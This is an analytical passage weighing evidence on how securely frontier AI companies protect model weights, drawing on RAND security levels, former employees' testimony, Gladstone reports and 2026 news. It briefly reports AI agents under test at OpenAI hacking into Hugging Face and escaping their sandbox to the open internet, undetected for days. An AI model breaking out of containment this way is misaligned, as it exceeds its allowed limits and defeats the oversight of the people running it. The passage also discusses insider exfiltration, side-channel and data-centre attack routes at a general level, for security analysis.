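The draft also weakens Dean's assumption that companies relied partly on Nvidia's confidential computing. According to the draft, the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host machine's main processor, and commercial designs aren't meant to resist physical attack. That leaves gaps that a state could exploit, and perhaps an insider with physical access to the machines.

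Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of vetting and monitoring for insiders. The strictest is for people who may enter the protected areas without an escort, and even those people must work under a two-person rule. Thiergart and colleagues describe this as the closest private companies can get to government clearances, and list whether it is enough as an open question. Vetting is the way to lower the rate in the arithmetic above, but the leading experts aren't sure how far companies can lower it by themselves.

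### Guesses about single companies

*The Hidden AI Frontier*, published by two guest authors in AI Frontiers in August 2025, said it was "impossible to say exactly" at which level each developer was operating. It cited one company's own statement, from the model card Google released with Gemini 2.5, which says that Google's security had "been aligned with RAND SL2".

That is one level below Dean's guess of SL3 for Google. Both may be right, because a company has little reason to claim more than its policy requires, and Google's policy at the time called for SL2 for models of that kind. But Google's only public statement did not support SL3, and Dean's guess relied on the company's maturity.

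*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post comparing companies' published safety claims, called Google's claim of SL2 "totally credible" even though Google hadn't justified it, and guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2. xAI said that its security could stop motivated non-state attackers, which amounts to claiming something like SL3 against outsiders. The post called this very implausible.

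These guesses fit Thiergart's picture of a group of developers around SL2, with weaker ones below. They also depend on how one interprets documents. The evidence on OpenAI was that the company appeared to think it met its own standard, without saying which attackers that standard would stop. "Slightly above SL2" is a reasonable reading of such a vague statement, but someone with more trust in OpenAI could justifiably put the figure half a level higher, and someone with less trust could put it half a level lower.

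### Level 3 in 2026

In May 2026, Theo Bearman raised the general estimate, writing in *Closing the AI Security Gap* that the security of frontier companies was "broadly equivalent" to RAND's SL3. The essay appeared in *The Attack Surface*, a newsletter from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Bearman took the definition of SL3 from RAND but gave no source for his rating of the companies.

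Bearman gave evidence that some companies had gone beyond SL3 in places. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes a rule that only approved programs may run on certain systems, which is an SL4 measure. It also describes limits on outgoing data. RAND's SL4 requires hardware to enforce such limits. Bearman noted that Anthropic enforced them in its network, so he counted them as progress towards SL4. He thought OpenAI might be taking similar steps but found less published about them.

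Dean had named limiting outgoing data as the main obstacle to level 3, so Anthropic's account is evidence of progress since 2024, although it is the company's description of its own systems. Bearman gave the same grade to frontier companies in general, including some that Thiergart had placed far lower a year earlier, and did not explain how those companies had caught up.

Bearman also argued in the essay that a run of security lapses at Anthropic that spring showed a "low baseline security posture", which seems hard to reconcile with his SL3 grade. Both could be true if the grade covers only the protections companies have built around their weights, and the lapses reflect how carefully they run everything else. But on RAND's scale, carelessness elsewhere also counts if it offers a route to the weights.

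Bearman's date closely matches Dean's forecast. A straight line through Dean's decimal scores puts the leading American company at almost exactly 3.0 in late May 2026. But neither man measured anything, and Bearman's "broadly" is a much looser standard than the 95 percent required by Dean's test. The sources for the Financial Times report later in the year gave a slightly lower grade.

### How far the estimates are independent

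No estimator openly took a number from another, but their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be, because they used the same scale and belonged to the same small community. Ladish drew on conversations with RAND's authors. Dean took his definitions from RAND and held his first poll at FAR.Labs, the Berkeley workspace of FAR.AI, which also published Thiergart's talk. Thiergart said in that talk that most of her listeners had probably seen AI 2027, so she knew the scenario before she gave her own view. Jason Clinton, whom Ladish named as the head of Anthropic's security team in 2024, later contributed to the Task Force's standard, as did the chief technology officer of Irregular, the security firm run by one of RAND's authors.

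Because of this overlap, a mistaken impression, for instance about how many researchers can copy a model, could spread through all the estimates without anyone noticing. The overlap doesn't make the estimates wrong, and it isn't surprising, since few people know how AI companies protect their weights and they probably know each other. Thiergart's figure probably adds the most new information, because it came from current dealings with several companies. Ladish's inside knowledge was two years old when he spoke, and the others worked mainly from assumptions or published documents.

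Estimates also lose their hedges when they are repeated. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Ladish's talk appeared, an automatically generated summary begins its key points with the claim that "Most AI labs are only at Security Level 2-3", dropping the words "informed guess". A reader who sees the summary first could easily mistake the range for a finding, and might suppose that it came from RAND, whose scale it uses.

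Writers with a more formal audience have mostly avoided numbers. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, compared the developers' security to Swiss cheese and relied on a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. The post *Implications of the AI security gap* says that AI companies are far from having security that could withstand a state, and cites RAND and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, said in her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that American AI companies were vulnerable to intrusions and insiders. Toner (2026) gave no security level and cited RAND's study, by then almost two years old, on the state of the companies' defences.

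## Former employees' accounts of security at OpenAI and other developers

Toner had also testified in September 2024, before a subcommittee of the same committee. The next witness, William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, made a far more specific claim about weights. He told the senators that for long periods he or hundreds of his colleagues could have stolen GPT-4. Three months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, from the same OpenAI team, had published a broader criticism of security at all the leading developers. Both men had worked inside a developer, while Dean had to guess how many people could reach a developer's weights. Neither had a security job there, and both had left by the middle of 2024.

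### Saunders on GPT-4

Saunders was a researcher on OpenAI's Alignment team, later the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to help people understand and control AI systems. He resigned in February 2024, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) of the hearing, so his three years began around the start of 2021 and ended almost a year after GPT-4's release.

*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) describes "long periods of time" when vulnerabilities would have let Saunders or hundreds of other engineers "bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced AI systems including GPT-4". Saunders repeated the sentence under oath almost word for word, with "employees" in place of "engineers".

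The verb "bypass" suggests that OpenAI did restrict access to the weights but that the restrictions had flaws. This bears on Dean's figure of 1,000 people with access. A company may give ten people permission to copy a model while several hundred others could get around the permission system, and anyone estimating the risk from insiders has to count the several hundred. If 300 people could get around it, Dean's rate of 0.5 percent would give a 78 percent chance that at least one of them was compromised, and a tenth of that rate would give 14 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because a thief also had to know about the flaw.

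Saunders did not claim in his statement that anyone took the weights. He also did not name the flaws or specify how hard they were to exploit, when they began and ended, or whether copying the files out would have set off an alarm. An engineer may well know about a flaw without knowing what would happen to someone who used it to steal the weights, so his statement is better evidence about access than about theft.

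If Saunders was right, OpenAI was not at SL3 during those periods, because it was vulnerable to its own staff. His claim also casts some doubt on whether it was at SL2. An outside hacker who tricks an employee into handing over a login gets that employee's access, and by his account any of several hundred logins would have been enough. The hacker would still have had to find the flaw, though, and perhaps only someone who knew OpenAI's systems well could have found it.

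Saunders expected the company to reply that it was improving, and said that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time. A new chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, joined OpenAI in October 2024, the month after the hearing. In November 2026 the company said that its main shared code repository did not contain the weights, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters story. Neither development contradicts Saunders, because a company can store its weights separately and still have faulty controls on them.

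The Reuters story also partly supports his account. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, when Saunders worked there, and had taken such concerns to the company's leaders and board. RAND's 2024 finding that developers had unfinished work on access and insider threats is also consistent with his account. Neither source describes the flaws Saunders had in mind, so readers have only his word for those. He testified under oath, about something OpenAI could have investigated. He also asked the senators to require outside testing of AI systems and told them he had lost faith in OpenAI's ability to make responsible decisions by itself. His advocacy may have led him to choose the worst example he knew, but inventing one would have been a large and needless risk.

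### Aschenbrenner's memo and essay

Aschenbrenner raised the subject while he still worked at OpenAI. Three people told Reuters that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", about his concern that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Later that year, after an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, he shared the memo with some members of the board. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

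The memo is more credible because Aschenbrenner wrote it while he still worked at OpenAI, and people who have left a company may remember its faults as worse than they seemed at the time. Reuters's sources confirm that the memo existed and what he called it, but not that China had broken into OpenAI.

On 4 June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, Aschenbrenner released a book-length essay called *Situational Awareness* (Kannegieter, 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*). It predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work, could arrive around 2027. In the security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner wrote that the leading developers could barely defend themselves against "scriptkiddies", amateurs who run hacking tools written by others. He compared the developers' security to that of a random start-up and thought it was probably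 worse than that of a defence contractor making bolts.

Taken literally, Aschenbrenner's remark about amateurs would put the whole industry at SL1. Ladish had guessed SL2 to SL3 four months earlier. Aschenbrenner was writing to alarm his readers, and his more careful passages suggest a higher level. He called the developers' security "good security for a startup" and proposed that they copy the practices of secretive hedge funds, which would be odd advice for companies that couldn't keep out amateurs.

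Most of the details he gave are about research secrets. He wrote that thousands of people across the developers knew the most important ones, that the companies did almost no background checks and had few internal barriers, and that staff kept material on online services that were easy to hack. He also described gossip at parties in San Francisco and office windows that passers-by could look through. A company could have all these problems and still guard its weights well, since several terabytes of data can't leak through gossip or a glimpse of a screen.

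In 2024 prosecutors charged a Google employee with stealing confidential AI material for China, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. According to the indictment, he pasted source code into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his own account. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner took the case as proof of how easily someone could evade security even at Google, which he thought was probably the best protected of the developers. This method works for source code because text files are small, but it would be impractical for a 2-terabyte model, so the case is poor evidence about the security of weights.

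Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote only briefly about weights. He thought stealing GPT-4 would do China little good without the recipe for making it, but he worried about the theft of later models. He argued that developers had to start work on adequate protection at once because it would take years to build. An unnamed security expert had told him that even after a crash effort by private companies, China could probably still steal the weights if it made them its top priority, and that only something like a government project could cut the chance below 10%. RAND had reached a similar view about SL5. Neither judgement shows whether a company was at SL2 or SL3 in 2024.

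Aschenbrenner did grade one named company, writing that Google DeepMind admitted to being at level 0 on the 0-to-4 security scale in its own safety framework. He matched Google's level 3 to defense against states such as North Korea and its level 4 to defense against the most capable states, so level 0 would be roughly RAND's SL1. That is below both Google's later claim of SL2 and Dean's guess of SL3, and it is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's own praise for Google's decades of investment in security. He may have mistaken a minimum set by the policy for a measurement of Google's actual security. He had never worked on Google's systems, so he was as much an outsider there as Dean.

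The chapter also mixes what Aschenbrenner had seen with what he had heard. He wrote about "the labs" in general, cited friends and rumours, and quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that China had penetrated every American developer and was downloading their research nightly. Readers can't tell which sentences describe OpenAI in 2023, the subject Aschenbrenner was best placed to write about.

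His account is most useful for explaining developers' motives. He argued that a security measure that slowed research by 10 percent might hurt a single developer against its rivals, although the country would be better off if every developer accepted the delay. That explains how people who believed their models would become vital to national security could still protect them as an ordinary start-up would. It also implies that security would improve mainly after a shock or under outside pressure.

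### Accounts from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, according to a Reuters source. Will DePue, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI in April, wrote on X that AI leaders could not "sacrifice velocity for security", even against the country's greatest adversaries. He gave no details of OpenAI's defences.

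The Reuters sources were more specific, saying that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. They also said research notes were kept on Slack and the code-hosting service GitHub. OpenAI and one of the sources said the company had since restricted access to sensitive work, and OpenAI added that much of its most sensitive work was in separate repositories with strict controls. The claim about the shared repository has some outside confirmation. In July, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the repository from there. An intruder who can read a company's code can look for flaws in the systems that protect the weights, but may not find any.

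Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, or closed environments, where researchers test new models. They said employees often modified these tools and the changes were not always checked. OpenAI replied that it "now" conducts regular reviews, which suggests that it previously did not.

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, published by The New York Times in September 2026, reported that two current employees had emailed executives months before the Hugging Face attack to warn that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could be released on time. Reporters saw the messages, which makes this the best documented of the internal warnings. An OpenAI spokesman said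 that the company took security reports seriously but recognised "a need to move faster".

A sandbox that fails to contain an AI agent is a serious fault, but the agent's weights don't necessarily escape too, because the model usually runs on separate servers and sends commands to the test machine. The warnings are still relevant to weight security, since a company that is slow to notice strange traffic leaving a test machine may also be slow to notice a large file leaving.

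Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told the New York City Council on 5 October 2026 that after the agents behind the attack reached the open internet, "it took days for OpenAI to find out" (quoted in Stan 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). If a theft of weights also went unnoticed for three days, a thief copying at 8 megabytes per second would have all of a 2-terabyte model by then, so the egress limit would have to be lower than that. However, Kokotajlo had no inside knowledge of the July events, and the systems that monitor the weights may be much better than those that monitored the tests.

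The Council's hearing lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. The warnings from former staff that made the news were about losing control of AI. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, described a culture of moving fast and fixing things later. By Stan's account, Coxon also said that AI writes most of the companies' code and that staff no longer check it very carefully. If so, this matters for security because intruders look for openings in unchecked code, but Coxon didn't tie it to any breach. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three and criticised Google's contract with the Pentagon.

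Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). On a podcast afterwards, he said he was "90% sure" that China already had spies at both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He argued that the developers vet their staff far less than defence contractors do and that an insider could take a model at any time.

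Coxon's 90 percent figure can be reached without inside knowledge. At Dean's rate, a company has a 90 percent chance of having at least one compromised employee once about 460 people have privileged access. Coxon apparently described no suspicious colleague, missing file or investigation, so his figure is best read as an insider agreeing with the outsiders' calculation. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*. Researchers from China make up 38 percent of the top AI specialists working in the United States, by the think tank MacroPolo's count, so this kind of suspicion falls on many innocent people.

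The insider case at OpenAI that has reached prosecutors involves an engineer who is a Saudi national. In October 2026 federal agents charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Reuters reported that he had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for an AI venture. If the charge is true, OpenAI did have a disloyal insider, though he was after conversations rather than model weights.

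Coxon's remark about vetting is better evidence than his 90 percent figure, because a researcher knows what checks he went through. The remark matches what Aschenbrenner wrote two years earlier, and Coxon's experience includes Anthropic.

### How far the testimony can be relied on

The accounts are easier to weigh with the end of each person's inside knowledge beside the claim.

| Witness | Job | Inside knowledge ends | Closest claim about theft |
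|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish | Part-time security staff, Anthropic | 2022 | Most developers at SL2 to SL3 |
| Saunders | Alignment researcher, OpenAI | February 2024 | Hundreds could have taken GPT-4 |
| Aschenbrenner | Alignment researcher, OpenAI | By June 2024 | Developers far from able to protect weights |
| DePue | Researcher, OpenAI | April 2026 | Leaders put speed before security |
| Coxon | Researcher, OpenAI, then Anthropic | September 2026 | Chinese spies very likely at both; weak vetting |

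Saunders's claim that hundreds of engineers could have taken OpenAI's models is the only precise one about weights, and it is more than two years old. People who left the companies in 2026 have more recent knowledge, but they spoke about priorities, vetting and probable spies. Together, these accounts don't show that hundreds of engineers can take OpenAI's newest model today. OpenAI may have fixed the flaws Saunders described before he resigned, but what Reuters's sources said about unreviewed tools is a reason not to assume it has fixed them all.

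A former employee can more easily show that a company missed a security level than that it reached one. One open route to the weights is enough to fail SL3, and a researcher who could have used that route knows it was open. Confirming SL3 would require knowing that every route was closed, including ones the researcher never saw. Saunders's testimony places OpenAI below SL3 for at least part of the period up to February 2024. This is consistent with Dean's grade of SL2 for December 2024, although that was after Saunders had left.

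Researchers are also poorly placed to judge how well a developer detects intrusions. Ladish is the only person in the table who worked in security, and most of the people who know which alarms work are still employed. Researchers' accounts are probably too pessimistic in one respect, because researchers notice weaknesses they could have exploited but not the monitoring that might have caught them. The accounts may also be too optimistic, since a researcher would not normally hear about an intrusion that the security team had kept quiet.

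The witnesses' agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Saunders and Aschenbrenner came from the same team and may have discussed the same incidents, and Reuters's sources may overlap with the employees who spoke to the New York Times. Employees who thought OpenAI's security was adequate also had little reason to resign over it or contact a reporter. Saunders said hundreds of engineers could have taken GPT-4. The others may have stayed silent because they disagreed with him, never noticed the problem, or had signed agreements not to speak.

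Many of the former employees had probably signed confidentiality agreements. In a letter to OpenAI about its agreements, Senator Grassley cited a complaint that OpenAI whistleblowers had sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024. Saunders attached to his testimony a letter that he and other current and former employees of frontier developers had signed. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies themselves. They asked developers not to enforce agreements against criticism and not to threaten people's vested financial benefits over it. They also accepted that companies could protect trade secrets and that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. An honest former employee may therefore leave out the details an outsider would need to check a claim, and would be right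 to do so if the flaw might still be open.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after they had accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). Researchers fired this way have a grievance, which is a reason to treat their accounts with some caution. But such dismissals may also discourage their colleagues from speaking, so some accounts may never become public. At a New York City Council hearing, lawmakers asked Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI about researchers the company had fired, allegedly for sharing information about rogue agents. She replied that she had not been involved and that the company had strong policies against retaliation, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*.

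Nearly all of this evidence is about OpenAI. The evidence on Anthropic consists of Ladish's knowledge from 2022 and Coxon's remarks on vetting and spies. Turner's reported complaints about Google concern its contracts and its plans for oversight, and prosecutors revealed the theft of source code there. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that other companies were not much better than OpenAI, but his experience was at OpenAI. These accounts are not enough to grade security at Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. A company whose former staff have not criticized it publicly may have stricter agreements or happier researchers rather than better security.

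## Reports for governments on theft by foreign states

Some laboratory staff took their worries to Gladstone AI, a small consultancy that briefs government officials on AI. Gladstone's long reports from 2024 and 2025 both include warnings that foreign states could steal from American developers. Its sources, nearly all unnamed, include former intelligence officers and special forces soldiers as well as AI researchers. The evidence for their claims is thinner on what China could do than on what it wants, and thinnest on what it has already done.

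### The action plan for the State Department

The US State Department paid for the 2024 report. Its Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation handles risks such as nuclear and biological weapons. In October 2022, the bureau invited bids for a study that could help it decide whether to monitor AI as well, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract, delivered the 247-page report in February 2024 and published it on 11 March.

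*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) draws on thirteen months of conversations with more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, staff of the large cloud companies, security experts and "formal and informal contacts" at the frontier developers. CNN reported that they also included top executives of AI companies. The study is mainly about people using AI as a weapon and humans losing control of it, so the 200 is not a count of people who discussed the security of model weights.

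In the executive summary, Harris and colleagues warn that inadequate security raises the risk that someone will steal the most advanced systems and use them against the United States, citing an earlier Gladstone document. The firm was blunter three months later, when Tech Newsday's *Top AI Labs Have Minimal Defense Against Espionage, Researchers Say* (2024) reported that Gladstone had found security often lacking at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Tech Newsday, Edouard Harris, Gladstone's chief technology officer, said that smaller developers were much worse protected than Google or Microsoft and that spies routinely stole American developments. He could have meant research ideas, code or weights, and ideas are far easier to steal.

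Most of the recommendations are about who may build powerful AI. Harris and colleagues proposed interim safeguards and export controls first, then a federal agency with licensing powers, and finally an international regime. According to TIME, they wanted Congress to outlaw training runs above a set amount of computing power, and the authorities to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights. They judged such rules by the "breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train a model as good as the world's best from scratch. In their example, the rules would keep that time at 18 months for a model like GPT-4. An actor who stole the weights wouldn't need to train the model, so the rules would delay only those who couldn't steal them.

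According to a disclaimer on its first page, the report reflects its authors' views and not the government's, and a State Department official who confirmed the commission to CNN repeated the point. In June 2024 the department told The Washington Times (2024) that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" it might use, and that people in AI disagreed about the nature and urgency of the risk. One bureau contracted for advice on AI, but that doesn't make Gladstone's findings an official assessment.

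David Bader, who directs a data science institute at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw "a lot of hype" in the report alongside real threats, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024). Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to ban large training runs, and asked whether a ban on open models would simply drive their makers to Europe. Although Allen criticised these remedies, he agreed that the developers were badly outmatched by Chinese intelligence when TIME asked him about Gladstone's next report.

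### The 2025 report and who was behind it

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) asked how the United States could run a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every task, without China stealing or sabotaging it. Over a year, they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, people who had run hacking campaigns for states, data-centre executives, and researchers and executives at leading developers.

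There is no sign that a government commissioned this report. Harris and Harris mention no client when they describe how they worked. Raw Story's *'Brutal gut-punch'* called the report "government-sponsored" and credited TIME, but Perrigo made no such claim in the TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. He wrote that Gladstone consults for the US government and that, according to the Harrises, an unredacted version of the report had circulated in the White House, which did not respond to him. Raw Story may have confused the report with the 2024 one.

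### China's aims

Former intelligence and defence officers told Harris and Harris that China's Ministry of State Security pressures people who have family or money in China. The pressure typically starts with small penalties, such as limits on a relative's healthcare, and can end in confiscated assets or imprisoned relatives. A former senior national security executive said colleagues had heard from a staff member at a Berkeley dormitory that Chinese students there panicked during a power cut because they could not make a compulsory check-in. If the story is accurate, it illustrates a method of control, but it involves students, not people at AI companies.

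A senior researcher at one developer said that well over half of frontier researchers were foreign-born and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. This indicates how many people China could try to pressure, but not how many it has approached or how many have given in.

Other analysts agree about China's aims. Recorded Future (2025), a private intelligence company, judged China "almost certain" to continue using economic espionage and recruiting foreign talent. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, described an illicit Chinese campaign to acquire American AI capabilities (Mahmood 2026), though his testimony was not an official finding. But a state's interest in the weights is not evidence of how well a developer protects them.

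### What an attacker could do

Harris and Harris reported that security at frontier developers had improved somewhat but was still "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks". That places the developers below SL4 but doesn't show whether they were at SL2 or SL3. Few outside analysts would dispute that they were below SL4. An unnamed expert who often works with the developers told Harris and Harris that reaching SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment". By that estimate, a developer that started when the report came out in April 2025 would reach SL4 no earlier than October 2026.

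Intelligence officials also said that states often train or back criminal and terrorist groups, which can then use techniques that most analysts expect only from states. On RAND's scale, such a group would be closer to OC4 than OC3. If many such groups exist, a developer at SL3 is safe from fewer criminals than the label suggests.

The most specific claim in the report came from a former OpenAI researcher who described two flaws. One let users, among other things, grant access to the weights of the company's most valuable model. The other would have let any employee copy weights off the servers undetected. An attack-testing team had found this second flaw and recorded it in internal documents and on Slack. He said that staff had flagged both flaws to the security teams and management, who left them unaddressed for months. He didn't know whether anyone had since fixed them.

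Together, the two flaws would have made the whole theft possible, from reaching the file to getting it out of the building. Saunders's testimony did not establish whether copying the files would set off an alarm. If the researcher was right, it would not have, and OpenAI was below SL3 while both flaws were open. But he gave no dates, and he and Saunders may have been describing the same flaw, so his account may not be independent evidence. OpenAI told Perrigo that it wasn't clear what the claims referred to but that "they appear outdated", which does not rule out that the flaws once existed.

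Harris and Harris added that China probably knew about these flaws too, since the two of them had found out. This doesn't follow, because the researcher had chosen to speak to them.

Harris and Harris also think analysts may underestimate side-channel attacks, in which a spy works out what a computer is doing from the electromagnetic signals, sound or vibration it gives off. The usual view is that such leaks are too slow to carry a whole model. At 1,000 bits per second, 2 terabytes would take about 500 years, while a 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second. Spies would therefore go after the key, but they would still have to copy the encrypted file. Harris and Harris consider it plausible that some states could extract weights directly under certain conditions, but they redacted their reasons. The evidence they did share was a demonstration in which hackers worked out the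 architecture of a small model from its power consumption. This is only modest support, because weights contain much more information than an architecture.

### Data centres

In November 2024, Harris and Harris and a group of former special forces and intelligence personnel visited a data centre housing AI clusters for one of the largest cloud companies. One former operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's security lead thought repairs would take between six months and a year. Harris and Harris valued the facility at about $2 billion. They redacted the details of the attack, but noted that cheap additions to the building could block its simplest versions.

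RAND's scale measures protection against theft, not sabotage, so a company could deserve an SL3 grade and still lose a data centre to sabotage. Harris and Harris argue that sabotage can also lead to theft, because a developer that loses its best-protected site during a race may move its work somewhere less secure, where a spy can get at the weights. They give no example of this happening.

Compromised parts offer a more direct route. Every server has a chip called the baseboard management controller, which monitors temperature, power and memory and keeps running when the server is off. It can also read the firmware that connects the hardware to the operating system, so someone who controlled the chip would be operating at a lower level than much of the server's security software. According to Harris and Harris, the Taiwanese company ASPEED makes about 70 percent of these chips. They expect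 that China is already targeting ASPEED but describe no compromised controller in an AI data centre.

Many of the other parts they worry about, such as Chinese-made transformers, matter more for sabotage than for theft. They also report that several teams had provisionally concluded that existing data centres could not be upgraded to withstand attacks by states. Nevo reached a similar judgement about existing facilities.

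Harris and Harris describe a visit to one AI data centre and interviews with people responsible for others, although the title of Perrigo's article refers to "every" AI data centre. They write that security practices vary widely between sites. All AI data centres are plausibly vulnerable to states, because they share suppliers and none was built to resist states, but the cheap attack may not work everywhere.

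### Whether anyone has taken the weights

Harris and Harris believe that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier developer, and that other powers probably have too. A former defence official with long experience in counterintelligence told them much the same. Like Coxon's 90 percent figure, this claim could be based on Dean's arithmetic, without any known spy. It could also be true of a company whose weights have never been stolen.

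Looking back on their research from 2022 to early 2024, they also wrote that, according to insiders, states were "regularly" stealing the weights of leading models. They named no company, model, date or state. As public confirmation of the insiders' concerns, they cited a Chinese group that had sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, the Google engineer who took trade secrets, and Chinese hackers who obtained a Microsoft key that gave them access to customers' cloud data. These cases show that Chinese spies target such companies and sometimes succeed, but none involves model weights.

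Researchers would rarely hear of a weight theft, so the insiders may have been passing on suspicions. One of them described a running joke that his company was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was "probably" spying on everything it did. The joke is almost word for word the title of a memo Aschenbrenner wrote at OpenAI in 2023. One may have inspired the other, which would suggest that Gladstone's insiders and the former employees who spoke publicly drew partly on the same office talk.

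Perrigo also reported that national security officials and data-centre operators had told the Harrises that someone attacked a top American technology company's AI data centre and stole intellectual property. He didn't name the company or the attacker, or say what was taken, which could have been anything from a chip layout to a model.

The lack of a Chinese model that matches the American ones is weak evidence that China has not stolen weights, since an intelligence service could run a stolen model in secret and would have good reason to. Some people doubt the theft on this basis, and Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, described their reasoning to The Washington Times, apparently as the developers' own. Mahmood cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. That gap would be harder to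 explain if China regularly passed stolen weights to its companies, but it is little help in judging whether Chinese intelligence services are using stolen weights in secret.

### Unnamed sources

Many of Gladstone's sources had good reasons to stay anonymous, such as confidentiality agreements or careers in classified work. But readers can't tell how many people a phrase like "several researchers" refers to, whether two quotations come from the same person, or when a former employee left. Redactions also hide much of the technical reasoning about what states can do.

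The sources varied in how sure they were. A former OpenAI researcher thought the company's leaders knew China had probably penetrated it, but he called this "just my guess" and said he had no direct knowledge of their thinking. A former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, spoke of how compromised one developer "might be". The Harrises wrote "almost certainly", which is as strong as the wording of their most confident source.

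Gladstone also has a commercial interest in official concern about AI, since it sells advice to the government and used the report to offer further briefings. That doesn't make its claims false, and Harris and Harris conceded that most developers had improved their security since the 2024 report, which weakened their case a little.

### Official assessments

One former researcher told Harris and Harris that the US government didn't really know what was happening inside the developers, and that the companies were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. Unlike Chinese agencies, American intelligence agencies also face constitutional limits on spying on American companies.

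More than 30 countries and international organisations backed the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) and nominated experts to advise on it. Those listed include China, the United Kingdom and the European Union, but not the United States, where most frontier AI developers are based. The report is not a British or EU assessment, although staff of the UK AI Security Institute worked in its secretariat and the British Crown owns the copyright. Its writers had full control of the content, and a disclaimer separates it from the views of the supporting governments.

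Bengio and colleagues wrote that there had been no confirmed, publicly documented weight theft by December 2025. This seems to contradict Gladstone's insiders, but both could be right, because an unnamed person's account of a theft at an unnamed company is neither confirmed nor publicly documented. Reviewers of Bengio and colleagues' drafts included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and RAND, as well as Dan Lahav, Asher Brass and Helen Toner, who had all taken part in earlier assessments. The report is a careful summary of existing public research, but its writers did not investigate the companies themselves, so it adds no independent evidence about the developers' security.

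Congress has looked more closely at what Chinese companies learn from American models' answers than at theft of weights. In a joint report dated 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rested on capabilities extracted from American models. Extraction here means distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, which doesn't require the weights. None of the report's five main findings is that China has stolen weights, but the report also has a classified annex.

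The finding on extraction might suggest that China doesn't have the weights, since a company that had them would have little need to copy a model's answers. But spies might have stolen the weights without sharing them with companies.

### Khanna's letters

On 30 September 2026, seven weeks before that report, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and asked what they had done to prevent theft, according to Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation.

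Khanna warned that a theft of weights by China could immediately eliminate America's lead in AI, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. Alper noted that there were few known cases of weight theft, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had reported many instances of extraction.

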